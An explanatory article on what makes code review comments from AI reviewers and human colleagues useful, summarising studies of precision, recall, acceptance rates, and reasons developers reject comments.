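# What makes automated review comments useful rather than noise

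## Review comments and the ways they can be useful

In code review, somebody other than the author examines a change to a program before it joins the shared code. In 1976 Michael Fagan described a formal version, the code inspection, in which a group went through the code line by line in long meetings. Many organisations now use a lighter process. The author submits the change through a review tool, and colleagues read it when they have time and leave review comments, which are written remarks that report a problem, suggest a change or ask a question.

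Programs write review comments too. Static checkers, which examine code without running it, flag things like unused variables. AI reviewers, which use language models to comment on code changes, can remark on almost anything and have spread fast. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, 93% of whom had seen an AI review bot comment on code they were reviewing. Comments are noise when they take more effort to read than they are worth, whether because they are false, trivial, repeated or irrelevant. Even an accurate reviewer can produce a lot of noise, since a true comment can still be trivial, repeated or irrelevant.

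### One small change, from submission to merge

A developer at an online shop might find the function that calculates the average rating on product pages clumsy, rewrite it, and open a pull request. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before anyone merges them into the project. The review tool shows the differences between the old and new code as a diff, with a minus sign beside each removed line and a plus sign beside each added one.

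```
 def average_rating(ratings):
-    if not ratings:
-        return None
-    total = 0
-    for r in ratings:
-        total += r
-    return total / len(ratings)
+    # teh mean of all ratings
+    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The changed lines here form one hunk, a contiguous block of changes. A larger pull request has many hunks, often in many files.

A few minutes later, an AI reviewer comments on the last line. The new code divides by the number of ratings, so it will fail for any product that nobody has rated. The old code checked for that case first. This is an inline comment because it is attached to particular lines. GitHub's help page *Commenting on a pull request* also describes comments on a whole file or on the pull request in general. A comment can include a code suggestion, which is replacement code that the author can apply directly. Here, the suggestion restores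 the missing check.

A review comment opens a thread where others can reply. The author applies the suggestion and clicks a button to resolve the thread, which collapses it. A colleague then reads the corrected diff, approves it, and merges. On GitHub, the person who opened the pull request and anyone with write access to the project can resolve a thread. A resolved thread therefore shows only that somebody considered the matter closed, since the author could also have resolved it after deciding to leave the code alone.

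Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet company's ordinary review cycle, in which a change waits in a queue, often for hours, until a reviewer leaves a few remarks about variable names, and then the wait begins again. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 inline conversations from 300 open-source projects and reports that 85–87% of those started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. The lack of a reply is hard to interpret, since the author of the change may have fixed the problem without replying or ignored the comment.

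### Who reads the comment

The author of a change needs to know what is wrong, where, and whether it is worth fixing. Reviewers could once assume that the author knew the code well, but that assumption is now less safe. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 49% said that authors fail to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted programming, while 26% said less often. A review comment may therefore need to include a reason that someone who wrote the code by hand would not have needed.

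A second reviewer, who has to approve the change, reads the comment for a different purpose. In the same survey, 89% of respondents said they check whether AI comments on pull requests they are reviewing are valid or relevant, and 57% said they use them to understand the change or decide where to look. Because this reviewer did not write the code, a claim that is easy to verify is more useful to them than a clever one.

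Review comments can also be useful to people who grade AI output. Companies that train language models pay contractors to rate the models' answers, then train the models on those ratings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave such contractors machine-written comments on code that ChatGPT had produced. Graders need to know whether an alleged bug is real and how far it should lower the score, but they don't have to fix it.

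The reader of a review comment can also be an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. When GitHub's Copilot agent wrote the pull request, GitHub advises reviewers to submit their comments in one batch, because Copilot may otherwise start work on individual comments before the review is complete. An agent can change code in response to a half-formed comment that a colleague would have asked about first.

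### Correct comments and useful comments

Accuracy is the easier property to define. Suppose an AI reviewer posts eight comments on a larger pull request that has ten real problems. Six comments each report a different real problem, and the other two are false positives, which report problems that do not exist. Precision, the share of posted comments that are correct, is 6/8, or 75%. Recall, the share of real problems that the comments report, is 6/10, or 60%. If the team then tells the AI reviewer to mention everything it suspects, the reviewer might post twenty comments and find nine of the ten problems. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to 45%, and the pull request's author has eleven false positives to disprove instead of two.

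Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that a set of comments that made more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Measuring recall requires a list of all the real problems, which nobody has in everyday work, so they paid contractors to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT and record each one. This makes the test less realistic, because planted bugs are on average more severe than the ones a model makes by itself, and harder for people to spot.

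Neither measure takes account of how much a problem matters. Go back to the shop's pull request and consider three comments that an AI reviewer might post on it:

- "Typo in the comment: 'teh' should be 'the'."
- "An empty list makes this line divide by zero. The old code returned `None`."
- "Ratings arrive from the web form as text, so `sum` will fail. Convert each one with `int()`."

The remark about the typo is what developers call a nitpick, a correct comment about something too minor to be worth the reader's time. The remark about the empty list is correct and prevents a crash. The remark about text is false because this shop's database has already turned every rating into a number, but the author must trace the data back to its source to find that out. An author in a hurry might comply, and `int()` would then cut a rating of 4.5 down to 4. A developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed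 described this kind of harm, in which people change the code because of an AI comment that looks plausible but makes no sense, and introduce a problem.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the difference into a formula while building OpenAI's own AI reviewer. The expected value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

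Some invented figures illustrate the calculation. Suppose the empty-list comment has a 90% chance of being right, would save two hours of debugging if right, takes two minutes to check, and would waste another ten minutes if wrong. Its value is 0.9 × 120 − 2 − 0.1 × 10, or 105 minutes. The typo comment is certainly right, but if it saves half a minute and takes one minute to read and act on, its value is minus half a minute. Trębacz and colleagues give a nearly identical example of a correct comment that can do net harm, one pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook. If the comment about text would also save two hours but has only a 30% chance of being right, takes twenty minutes to check, and would waste another hour if wrong, its value is 0.3 × 120 − 20 − 0.7 × 60, or minus 26 minutes.

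An AI reviewer that posted only correct remarks about typos would have perfect precision, but people would soon stop reading its comments. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that contains no errors and raises two minor quibbles. They lean towards the first, and they had contractors score completeness, invented bugs or nitpicks, and overall helpfulness separately to keep this trade-off visible. In practice, triviality may be a more common complaint than inaccuracy. In the 2026 survey, 42% of developers encountered nitpicking AI comments at least half the time, and 35% encountered inaccurate ones that often.

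### What a useful comment achieves

The formula works best for defects, where someone can at least estimate the hours a fix saved. Other benefits are harder to measure. A comment that leads the author to rename a confusing variable helps whoever edits the file later, though it changes nothing for the shop's customers. A comment that points to the team's conventions may improve later changes even if the author leaves the current one as it is. A comment can also help a reviewer decide whether to accept or reject a change, even if the code stays the same.

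Developers misjudge what kinds of comments reviews produce. In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they wrote in it. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments by hand. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and just five were about security. The most common category, at 29%, was code improvements: better practices, removal of unused code, and easier reading. The second most common was understanding, where reviewers asked what a change was for and authors answered.

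Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to that need to understand. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of the change than any other goal, and a reviewer who lacks it can still comment on formatting. The explanation fits the interviews well, but the 14% deserves some caution. The comments came from threads with at least two comments, so the sample could not include a defect that the author fixed without replying. All but one of the interviewees mentioned learning as a reason to review, yet even fewer comments, 12 of the 570, were specifically about passing on knowledge.

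AI reviewers write a different mix of comments. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the first comment of each of their conversations into the Microsoft study's categories, and its labels agreed closely with a human check. More than 95% of AI comments concerned code improvement or defects, with defects at about 40%. When human reviewers looked at code written by a person, 31% of their comments were aimed at understanding it, with questions like "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Another 4–6% of human reviewers' comments passed on knowledge. By topic, the AI reviewers of 2025 came closer to what Microsoft's programmers had said they wanted than those programmers' human colleagues did in 2013. But the labels cover only what a comment is about, so a comment about a defect that does not exist counts the same as one about a real defect.

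Researchers disagree about whether the missing kinds of comment matter. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used practitioners' discussions to develop a theory that automated review undermines both knowledge transfer and a team's sense of shared ownership of its code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can serve every goal of review, including knowledge transfer, at lower cost. AI reviewers rarely passed on knowledge in the conversations from open-source projects, but this does not show that they cannot. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked, 62% said that review feels less like mentoring than it did, and 19% disagreed. Code authors are partly responsible, because they don't learn from a reviewer's comments if they pass them straight to a coding agent.

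The clearest case of a better decision comes from grading. McAleese and colleagues ran their model over ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated flawless. When the model reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the comment at hand, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without such comments, a second contractor marked down "flawless" answers to a similar degree only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Still, the comments changed people's verdicts, an effect that would not show up in a study that looked only for edits to the code.

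### Critics, agents and trajectories

The model in that experiment, CriticGPT, is a critic, which is a model that judges or comments on another model's output. It takes a question and an answer and writes comments that each refer to a quoted passage of the answer. An AI reviewer of agent-written code is also a critic. Other critics examine how an agent worked by reading its trajectory, the recorded sequence of its steps on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results as parts of a trajectory. A label on a step then serves the same purpose as an inline comment. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes scoring such a record to find where the agent did well or made mistakes.

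It is reasonable to expect findings about code review to apply to critics' comments too. A critic's comment has the same form as a reviewer's and involves the same trade-off between precision and recall, and a person with limited time often has to check it. Whether a person or an agent wrote the code also seems to make little difference as long as the comments are about a diff. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of their AI reviewer's comments led to a code change when an agent had written the whole pull request, compared with 53% when a person had.

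A trajectory is harder to review than a diff because mistakes in it propagate. If an agent reads the wrong table at its fourth step, the next thirty steps may be competent work on the wrong data, and a comment on the last of them can be correct but useless. The record can also mislead a reviewer about the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The CriticGPT experiments did not cover these difficulties, since the test cases were mostly short pieces of code, without multiple files or a repository to search.

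Automated checks can also differ in purpose. Developers use some only to score a model's work during training, so no human reads the output. Trębacz and colleagues want such a check to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that it will be over-sensitive, but for the reviewer they provided to developers, they deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms. The needs of human graders fall somewhere between. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance of missed and invented bugs would serve graders best, because it was too expensive to run a separate round of data collection and training for every setting.

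## Which human reviewers' comments developers act on

Researchers studied the usefulness of human reviewers' comments for years before AI reviewers became common, and designers of AI reviewers now build on that work. For example, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on studies of human comments to propose an agent that would judge the usefulness of both human and AI comments.

### What Microsoft's developers called useful

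Most of the other studies follow *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, by Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015). It began with interviews of seven developers from four Microsoft projects. Each developer looked at 20 to 25 randomly chosen comments from colleagues on their recent changes, rated each one as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, and explained why.

Together the interviewees rated 145 comments and put almost 69% in the first two groups. They found most comments about functional defects useful, including logic errors and wrong calls to other code. They also valued comments about cases where the code would fail, like the empty list in the shop example. Newcomers to a team appreciated advice on its conventions and which libraries to use. The interviewees disagreed about nitpicks, such as remarks on indentation or naming. Some rated them useful, and others only somewhat useful because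 such fixes help with long-term maintenance but are not essential.

The comments that the interviewees found not useful were mostly false positives, questions reviewers asked to understand the code, praise, and remarks about work for a later release. The interviewees judged a comment by whether it improved the code, although a question may also teach the reviewer something and praise may encourage the author. Comments aimed at understanding were common in Bacchelli and Bird's Microsoft sample, so reviewers often wrote comments that helped themselves more than the author.

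### From 145 ratings to 1.5 million comments

To study comments on a larger scale, Bosu and colleagues needed a program that could recognise useful ones. They labelled another 844 comments by hand, following what the interviewees had told them, and counted "somewhat useful" comments as useful. To check their consistency, all three researchers labelled the same 100 comments, and they disagreed on only three of the 100.

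They then trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts comments by applying a series of tests to each one. The first test is whether anyone later changed the code within one line of the comment. 88% of the comments that passed this test were useful, and 78% of all useful comments passed it. Other tests cover whether someone marked the thread as resolved or as "won't fix", how many comments the thread has, the comment's tone, and how late in the review it came.

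When the developer who wrote the change did not reply in the thread, 88% of the comments were useful, compared with 49% when the developer did reply. The researchers read the threads and concluded that developers who did not reply had often agreed and fixed the problem, while many replies answered a question or rejected a false positive.

To test the classifier, the researchers asked five developers to label 125 comments from their own reviews. The developers labelled 97 useful and 28 not useful. The classifier correctly identified 91 of the 97 useful comments but only 14 of the other 28, so it was much better at recognising good comments than bad ones.

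The researchers applied the classifier to 1,496,340 comments that developers wrote in 190,050 reviews across five large Microsoft projects: Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio. It classified 65.5% of the comments as useful to the code's author, and between 63% and 69% in each project.

Having reviewed the file before made the largest difference. Among reviewers who had, 65–71% of comments were useful, compared with 32–37% among those reviewing it for the first time. The share rose over roughly the first five reviews of a file and then levelled off at 70–80%. Having changed the file before helped less, raising the share from 60% to 71% in Bing but only from 62% to 63% in Exchange. New employees improved during their first year in every project except Exchange. Being on the code author's team hardly mattered.

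Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers who know a file also know its design constraints, while first-time reviewers ask questions or report problems that don't exist. They still advise teams to include inexperienced reviewers, who need the practice, alongside one or two experienced ones.

The share of useful comments also fell as the number of files in a change grew. The researchers attribute this to reviewers skimming large changes, then asking more questions and raising more false alarms. They recommend small, incremental changes. Comments on source code were useful 70% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on make files, which control how a program is built.

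All of these comparisons depend on the classifier. For instance, if it made more mistakes on large changes than on small ones, those mistakes could hide a real effect of size or create a false one. Bosu and colleagues saw no reason to expect this pattern but acknowledge that they had no evidence either way.

### Comments that share words with the code

The Microsoft classifier relies on what happened after the comment, so it cannot help a reviewer who is still writing one. Rahman, Roy and Kula (2017), in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, tried to predict usefulness when a comment is submitted. They collected 1,116 inline comments from four commercial systems at one company and counted a comment as useful if it led to a code change within ten lines. By this definition, 44.47% were not useful, because the code stayed the same or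 changed only in unrelated places.

Useful comments shared more vocabulary with the code under review. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. If each distinct word counts once, the formula is

shared words ÷ √(words in the comment × words in the line of code).

The shop's line `return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)` has four distinct words. The comment "`len(ratings)` is zero for unrated products" has five, not counting common words like "is" and "for", and shares two of them with the code. The similarity is 2 ÷ √(5 × 4), or about 0.45. The comment "Is this safe?" would score 0 because it shares no words with the code. In the company's data, the median similarity was 0.24 for useful comments and 0.17 for the others.

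Useful comments also contained slightly more code, such as variable names, and slightly fewer common words, but they were no easier to read. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in how many questions the two groups contained, although interviewees at Microsoft had dismissed questions that reviewers asked only to understand the code.

The prediction model RevHelper uses five properties of a comment's text and three measures of the reviewer's experience. The textual properties are reading ease, similarity to the changed lines, and the shares of common words, questions and code. The experience measures are how often the reviewer has changed the file, how often they have reviewed it, and how well they know the external libraries it uses. RevHelper feeds these into a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

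RevHelper predicted usefulness correctly for 66% of comments, compared with about 55% for calling every comment useful. It reached 57% using only the text and 65% using only the reviewer's experience. On a separate set of 366 comments, it was right 65% of the time, while calling every comment useful was right 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues reply that a tool that never flags a bad comment cannot help reviewers improve. That is fair, but RevHelper caught only 29% of the bad comments in this set, and only 35% of the comments it flagged were bad. Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a single comment is useful, even though it distinguishes useful comments on average.

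Familiarity also has a weaker effect in the company's data than in Microsoft's. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report imply that about 56% of comments from people who had reviewed the file before were useful, compared with 51% from people who had not. Having changed the file before was associated with a slightly lower rate, 54% compared with 57%. Experience still improved the model's predictions more than the text did, perhaps because decision trees can fit irregular patterns, or because the experience counts helped distinguish particular reviewers.

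### How open-source developers graded comments

A yes-or-no label puts a comment about a variable name in the same group as one about a critical defect. Turzo and Bosu wanted a finer scale for *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023), their study of the large open-source community formerly called OpenStack. They sorted 2,500 comments from the community's Nova project by kind, then surveyed OpenDev developers about 16 of those kinds and received 160 usable responses.

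The respondents rated a short definition of each kind of comment from 1 to 5, then rated two real examples from 1 to 10 without being told which kind the examples represented. Turzo and Bosu halved the example score and averaged it with the definition score. The table shows some of their results alongside the opinions of the Microsoft interviewees.

| Kind of comment | Microsoft interviewees | OpenDev rating out of 5 | Share of Nova comments |
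|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong functionality | Useful | 4.38 | 0.5% |
| Input validation | Useful | 4.16 | 3.7% |
| Logic error | Useful | 4.11 | 2.3% |
| Different solution | Somewhat useful | 4.00 | 8.5% |
| Question | Not useful | 3.99 | 13.6% |
| Design discussion | Mostly useful | 3.87 | 3.6% |
| Documentation | Useful or somewhat useful | 3.73 | 33.3% |
| Praise | Not useful | 3.03 | 4.2% |
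| Layout, such as indentation | Useful or somewhat useful | 2.92 | 3.9% |

Both groups valued comments about defects most, but their reviewers mostly wrote about other things. The groups disagreed most clearly about questions. Turzo and Bosu also list design discussion as a difference, but the Microsoft interviewees had mostly found it useful.

The studies may disagree about questions partly because their methods differed. Microsoft's developers judged a random selection of the comments they had received. Turzo and Bosu chose examples whose point was clear from the comment and the code around it, so their respondents never saw the vague questions that authors find tiresome. The choice of examples did affect other ratings. Comments about logic errors scored 4.51 when respondents rated a definition of the category but 3.71 when they rated an example, while comments about validation rose from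 3.81 to 4.50.

Wording also mattered to these developers. When they described in their own words what makes a review useful, 44% mentioned finding defects, and 28% mentioned language that is respectful, constructive or easy to understand.

Turzo and Bosu then looked for factors associated with useful comments. They scored a Nova comment zero if the code's author had neither accepted it nor put it off for later. Otherwise, its score was the average rating of the examples of its kind. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project wrote higher-scoring comments. Scores were lower when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work, and when the review took longer. The score had no detectable link to whether the reviewer had reviewed the file before, or to the number of files in the change. All the factors together explained very little, with a goodness of fit of 0.026,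 where 0 means they explain nothing.

Change size mattered more in a second analysis, which compared kinds of comment. With ten times as many changed lines, the odds that a comment was about documentation rather than a functional defect were 29% higher. Changing more files instead made comments about functional defects relatively more likely, perhaps because such changes contain more defects. The case for keeping changes small is therefore stronger for lines than for files.

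Fu (2022), in *Understanding Code Snippets in Code Reviews*, found that developers on two OpenStack projects accepted about 68% of the code that reviewers suggested. According to *Demystifying Code Snippets in Code Reviews* (2023), developers who refused a suggestion did so mainly because it was flawed or because they held a different opinion, so even a sound suggestion can be refused.

### Different meanings of "useful"

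The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Rahman and colleagues counted a comment as useful only if the code changed within ten lines of it, and found that 56% were. The Microsoft classifier, which was built to match code authors' judgements but relies heavily on nearby changes, classed 65.5% as useful. Turzo and Bosu also counted comments that the code author acknowledged or put off for later, and found about 77% useful. For *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness* (2021), Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues had code authors at a Samsung research centre in Bangladesh rate 2,004 comments, most through a web form and the rest in interviews. They rated 81% as useful. The gap between 56% and 81% may reflect the definitions as much as the quality of the reviewing.

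The properties of useful comments can reverse from one dataset to another. Ahmed and Eisty (2025), in *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, compared three public collections: the RevHelper data, the OpenDev data, and comments from Google's Chromium project, where a comment counts as useful if the author clicked "Done". Their later paper, *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (2026), lists the correlations. Longer comments tended to be less useful in Chromium (−0.20) and more useful in OpenDev (+0.15), while length was barely correlated with usefulness in the RevHelper data (−0.03). Question marks were associated with less useful comments in Chromium (−0.21) but not in OpenDev (+0.04). The datasets differ in both their projects and their definitions of usefulness, so we can't tell from these figures which difference causes the reversal. Either way, one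 project's results are a poor basis for a general rule such as "keep comments short".

The studies also overlap in authorship and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Amiangshu Bosu worked on the Microsoft, Samsung and OpenDev studies, and Rahman and colleagues adapted the Microsoft definition. *Explaining Explanation* (2023), a study of how reviewers explain their comments, uses the Microsoft decision tree to identify useful comments.

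The correlations also don't show what would happen if a team changed its habits, because nobody assigned reviewers to files at random. People who review the same file repeatedly may be its regular maintainers, and a newcomer who read the file five times might still not comment as they do. The advice to use reviewers who know the file is sensible, but it rests mainly on the Microsoft result, which the commercial data support only weakly and the OpenDev data do not support.

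### The standing of a colleague

A developer may also act on a comment because of who wrote it. At the Samsung centre, every change needs two approvals, one of them from a senior developer. An author who disagrees with a senior reviewer about a variable name may rename it anyway to get the change merged. Studies that measure usefulness by code changes would count that comment as useful. Experienced reviewers' comments could therefore appear more useful partly because of the reviewers' authority. Personal ties seem to matter little, as a result from Microsoft suggests that comments from the author's own team were no more useful than those from other teams.

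An AI reviewer doesn't have the same relationship with the author. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) observes that trust in review has traditionally depended on shared context and on people knowing each other, and that developers judge AI comments differently from human ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research which found that an AI reviewer disrupts the sense that author and reviewer are accountable to each other. If people respond to comments because of that sense of accountability, an AI reviewer's comment could have less effect than an identical one from an experienced colleague.

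An author's silence means something different after an AI comment than after a colleague's. At Microsoft, silence after a colleague's comment usually meant that the author had accepted it. In the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues, 45% of developers frequently saw AI comments that the author had not interacted with at all, and 23% at least sometimes saw unanswered ones that they felt needed a response. A classifier that learned from human reviews to treat silence as agreement could count many ignored AI comments as useful.

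## Relevance and length: why AI comments are accepted or rejected

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers responded to 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers: GitHub's Copilot, Cursor, and OpenAI's Codex. The comments came from 341 Python projects on GitHub, each with at least 1,000 pull requests and 50 contributors.

Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Marking a comment as resolved does not prove that anyone fixed the problem, as Alenezi (2026) argues in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*. Zhong and colleagues used a stricter measure, checking whether a related change followed the comment and stayed in the merged code. When an AI reviewer commented on code written by a person, 24.5% of conversations led to such a change without further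 discussion, compared with 47.6% when a human reviewer commented.

The three tools also comment on different things. Functional defects make up about 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex but only 18% of Copilot's. Copilot more often proposes a different solution or better documentation. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as useful if a person resolved its thread or the author replied that they had fixed the problem. About 67% of comments on functional problems were useful, compared with 74% of comments on evolvability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change. The mix of topics could explain why Cursor's comments were useful slightly less often than Copilot's, but it probably doesn't explain the much lower rate for Codex.

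These figures may not describe the current tools. Cynthia and colleagues collected their data in early 2026. That March, GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer, promising less noise and more actionable comments (GitHub, *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*, 2026).

### Why developers turned comments down

Pull request authors replied to only 655 of the 15,652 unresolved comments. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the threads with replies and grouped them by how the pull request author responded. They also separated core developers, the most active fifth of a project's contributors, from everyone else.

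| Author's response | Threads | From core developers | From others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 | 54 | 60 |
| Defended an intentional design decision | 112 | 81 | 31 |
| Called the suggestion incorrect | 67 | 32 | 35 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned its claim | 39 | 25 | 14 |
| Wanted more discussion | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 | 24 | 7 |
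| Put the suggestion off for later | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Accepted the drawback as a trade-off | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Pointed out that the code already handled the problem | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Dismissed the comment as low in value | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Another four threads fitted none of these groups. In 114 threads, the author had accepted the comment, often with a reply like "Done", but never closed the thread. Among the other 356, the most common response, from 31% of authors, was that the code was meant to work that way. Another 19% said the suggestion was incorrect.

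The paper takes its title from a developer who dismissed an AI comment with "No it isn't, go home copilot you're drunk". In one of the threads about design, an AI reviewer warned that an alert was slow to disappear from the screen, and the developer answered, "Desired behaviour, only shouldn't exist on next load." In another case, an AI reviewer warned about a possible problem with some input, and the developer pointed to a check four lines above that already handled it.

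Core developers wrote 81 of the 112 replies that defended a design, or 72%. The paper's summary wrongly presents this figure as the share of core developers' rejections that concerned design. Excluding accepted comments, design decisions account for 35% of core developers' threads and 25% of other developers'. Other developers were twice as likely to call a suggestion incorrect, at 28% compared with 14%. Core developers may defend designs more often because they are more likely to know why the code looks as it does, or to have made the decision themselves.

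A second study found more errors. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer that also searches the rest of the project and runs static checkers. It covered 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received replies, from 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. A language model sorted the replies, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' labels on a sample. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, referred 7.3% to colleagues for discussion, and rejected 56.3%.

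Lin and colleagues then sorted the 17,500 rejections by reason. In 43.3%, the comment was a false positive. In 23.7%, the developer had knowingly chosen an imperfect solution, and in 18.3% they preferred their own style. Another 10.0% were outside the purpose of the pull request, and 4.7% repeated something the developers had already dealt with.

False positives top this list, whereas design decisions top the other. Part of the difference may come from the samples. Cynthia and colleagues looked only at open threads, so their table would omit cases where a developer explained that a comment was false and then closed the thread. The categories also differ. Trade-offs and preferences together account for 42.0% of CodeRabbit's rejections, almost as many as false positives. Both studies therefore suggest that many comments would be unwanted even if they were accurate.

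Neither study shows how often developers reject AI comments overall, because both took developers' reasons from threads with replies. CodeRabbit posted 332,693 comments in the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, and fewer than one in ten received a reply. Replies probably overrepresent disagreement, as they did in the Microsoft reviews.

Over the 25 months, the share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Invalid comments accounted for a smaller share of the rejections over time, and deliberate trade-offs for a larger one. If that continues as models become more accurate, a larger proportion of rejections will depend on what the developer intended.

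### Why a deliberate choice can look like a mistake

In one rejected comment, CodeRabbit proposed error handling for a new function that fetched a record from a server and did nothing if the request failed. The developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase."

Another developer could have written the same lines because they forgot to handle errors. A reviewer that sees only the diff cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must either comment and bother the developer who made a deliberate choice, or stay silent and miss the other's mistake. A more capable model could estimate which case is more likely, but it could not tell for certain from the code, because the difference lies in the developer's plans.

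The shop's rating function has a similar ambiguity. The old version returned `None` for a product without ratings. An AI reviewer might suggest returning 0 instead, so that the function always produces a number. But if the product page shows "No ratings yet" when it receives `None`, the change would make it show zero stars, and new products would look badly rated. The reviewer could discover this by reading the code for the product page. It could only learn that the shop's owner had asked for the message after complaints from sellers if somebody had written that down.

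More access to code therefore solves only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues traced the causes of CodeRabbit's 7,570 false positives:

- In 43.4%, it misunderstood the very code under review.
- In 43.0%, it did not understand how the system as a whole was designed or behaved.
- In 10.3%, it missed code in other files.
- In 3.3%, it overlooked something about the development process.

Missing files caused a larger share of the redundant comments, at 38.1%. Another 34.8% came from neglecting the development process, such as existing tickets. One developer told CodeRabbit that the problem already had a ticket and that they had raised the same point with it before. Over half of the out-of-scope comments also came from neglecting the process. In one project, a pull request that only reorganised a component drew a warning about the component's styling technique.

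Developers in the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues described similar gaps. Of those surveyed, 32% reported incorrect comments because the AI lacked unwritten project knowledge, and 28% reported them because it lacked code or documentation outside the pull request. To reduce such errors, 46% gave the AI reviewer access to more code or documents. A team can also record its reasons where the reviewer will find them. For example, the note "prototype, error handling comes later" in the pull request description would have given CodeRabbit the fact it lacked.

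Comments about design also less often lead to changes when replies aren't considered. *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,000 comments that an AI reviewer posted at the software company Atlassian in June and July 2025. It counted a comment as resolved if a later commit changed the exact line the comment was on. By this measure, developers resolved 43.3% of comments about readability, 41.9% about bugs, 36.2% about maintainability, and 28.6% about design.

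The measure may explain part of the gap. Renaming a variable changes the line under the comment, but a developer who accepts a remark about design may restructure another file and leave that line alone. The labels from the language model that sorted the comments also agreed only moderately with human labels, so some comments are probably in the wrong group. Goldman and colleagues suggest that unresolved comments may lack clarity, relevance or simplicity, but did not measure those qualities.

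Developers rejected CodeRabbit's functional and evolvability comments at similar rates (56.2% and 56.7%), but often for different reasons. They rejected 35.1% of functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of evolvability comments. The more common objection to evolvability comments was that the advice did not suit the developer's plans or habits. A tool's makers could reduce rejections for invalid comments by checking claims more carefully, but they would need to know the team to reduce rejections for unsuitable advice.

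### Code suggestions, length and explanations

Cynthia and colleagues also looked for properties that useful comments share. The clearest was a code suggestion. Of the comments with one, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without.

They then used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. It gives each effect as an odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the odds that a comment without a code suggestion was useful are 64.6 ÷ 35.4, or about 1.8 to 1. With a suggestion, they are 75.5 ÷ 24.5, or about 3.1 to 1. The odds ratio is the second number divided by the first, about 1.7. A ratio above 1 means that comments with the property were more likely to be useful, below 1 means they were less likely, and 1 means no difference.

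In the model, the odds ratio for code suggestions is 1.62 after adjusting for the other properties. This would raise a comment's chance of being useful from 64.6% to about 75%, so a suggestion does not make a comment 62% more likely to be useful.

The table lists the effects that were statistically significant. A dash means that the study reports no significant effect for that group.

| Property of the comment | All comments | Functional | Evolvability |
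|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a code suggestion | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Length, on a logarithmic scale | 0.93 | 0.86 | – |
| Includes any explanation | 0.59 | – | 0.58 |
| Explains by citing a rule | 1.14 | – | 1.10 |
| Explains by describing a benefit | 1.09 | 1.07 | – |
| Explains by giving an example | 1.08 | – | – |
| Relevance, per point out of 10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Conciseness, per point out of 10 | 1.06 | – | 1.08 |
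| Clarity, per point out of 10 | 1.02 | – | 1.03 |

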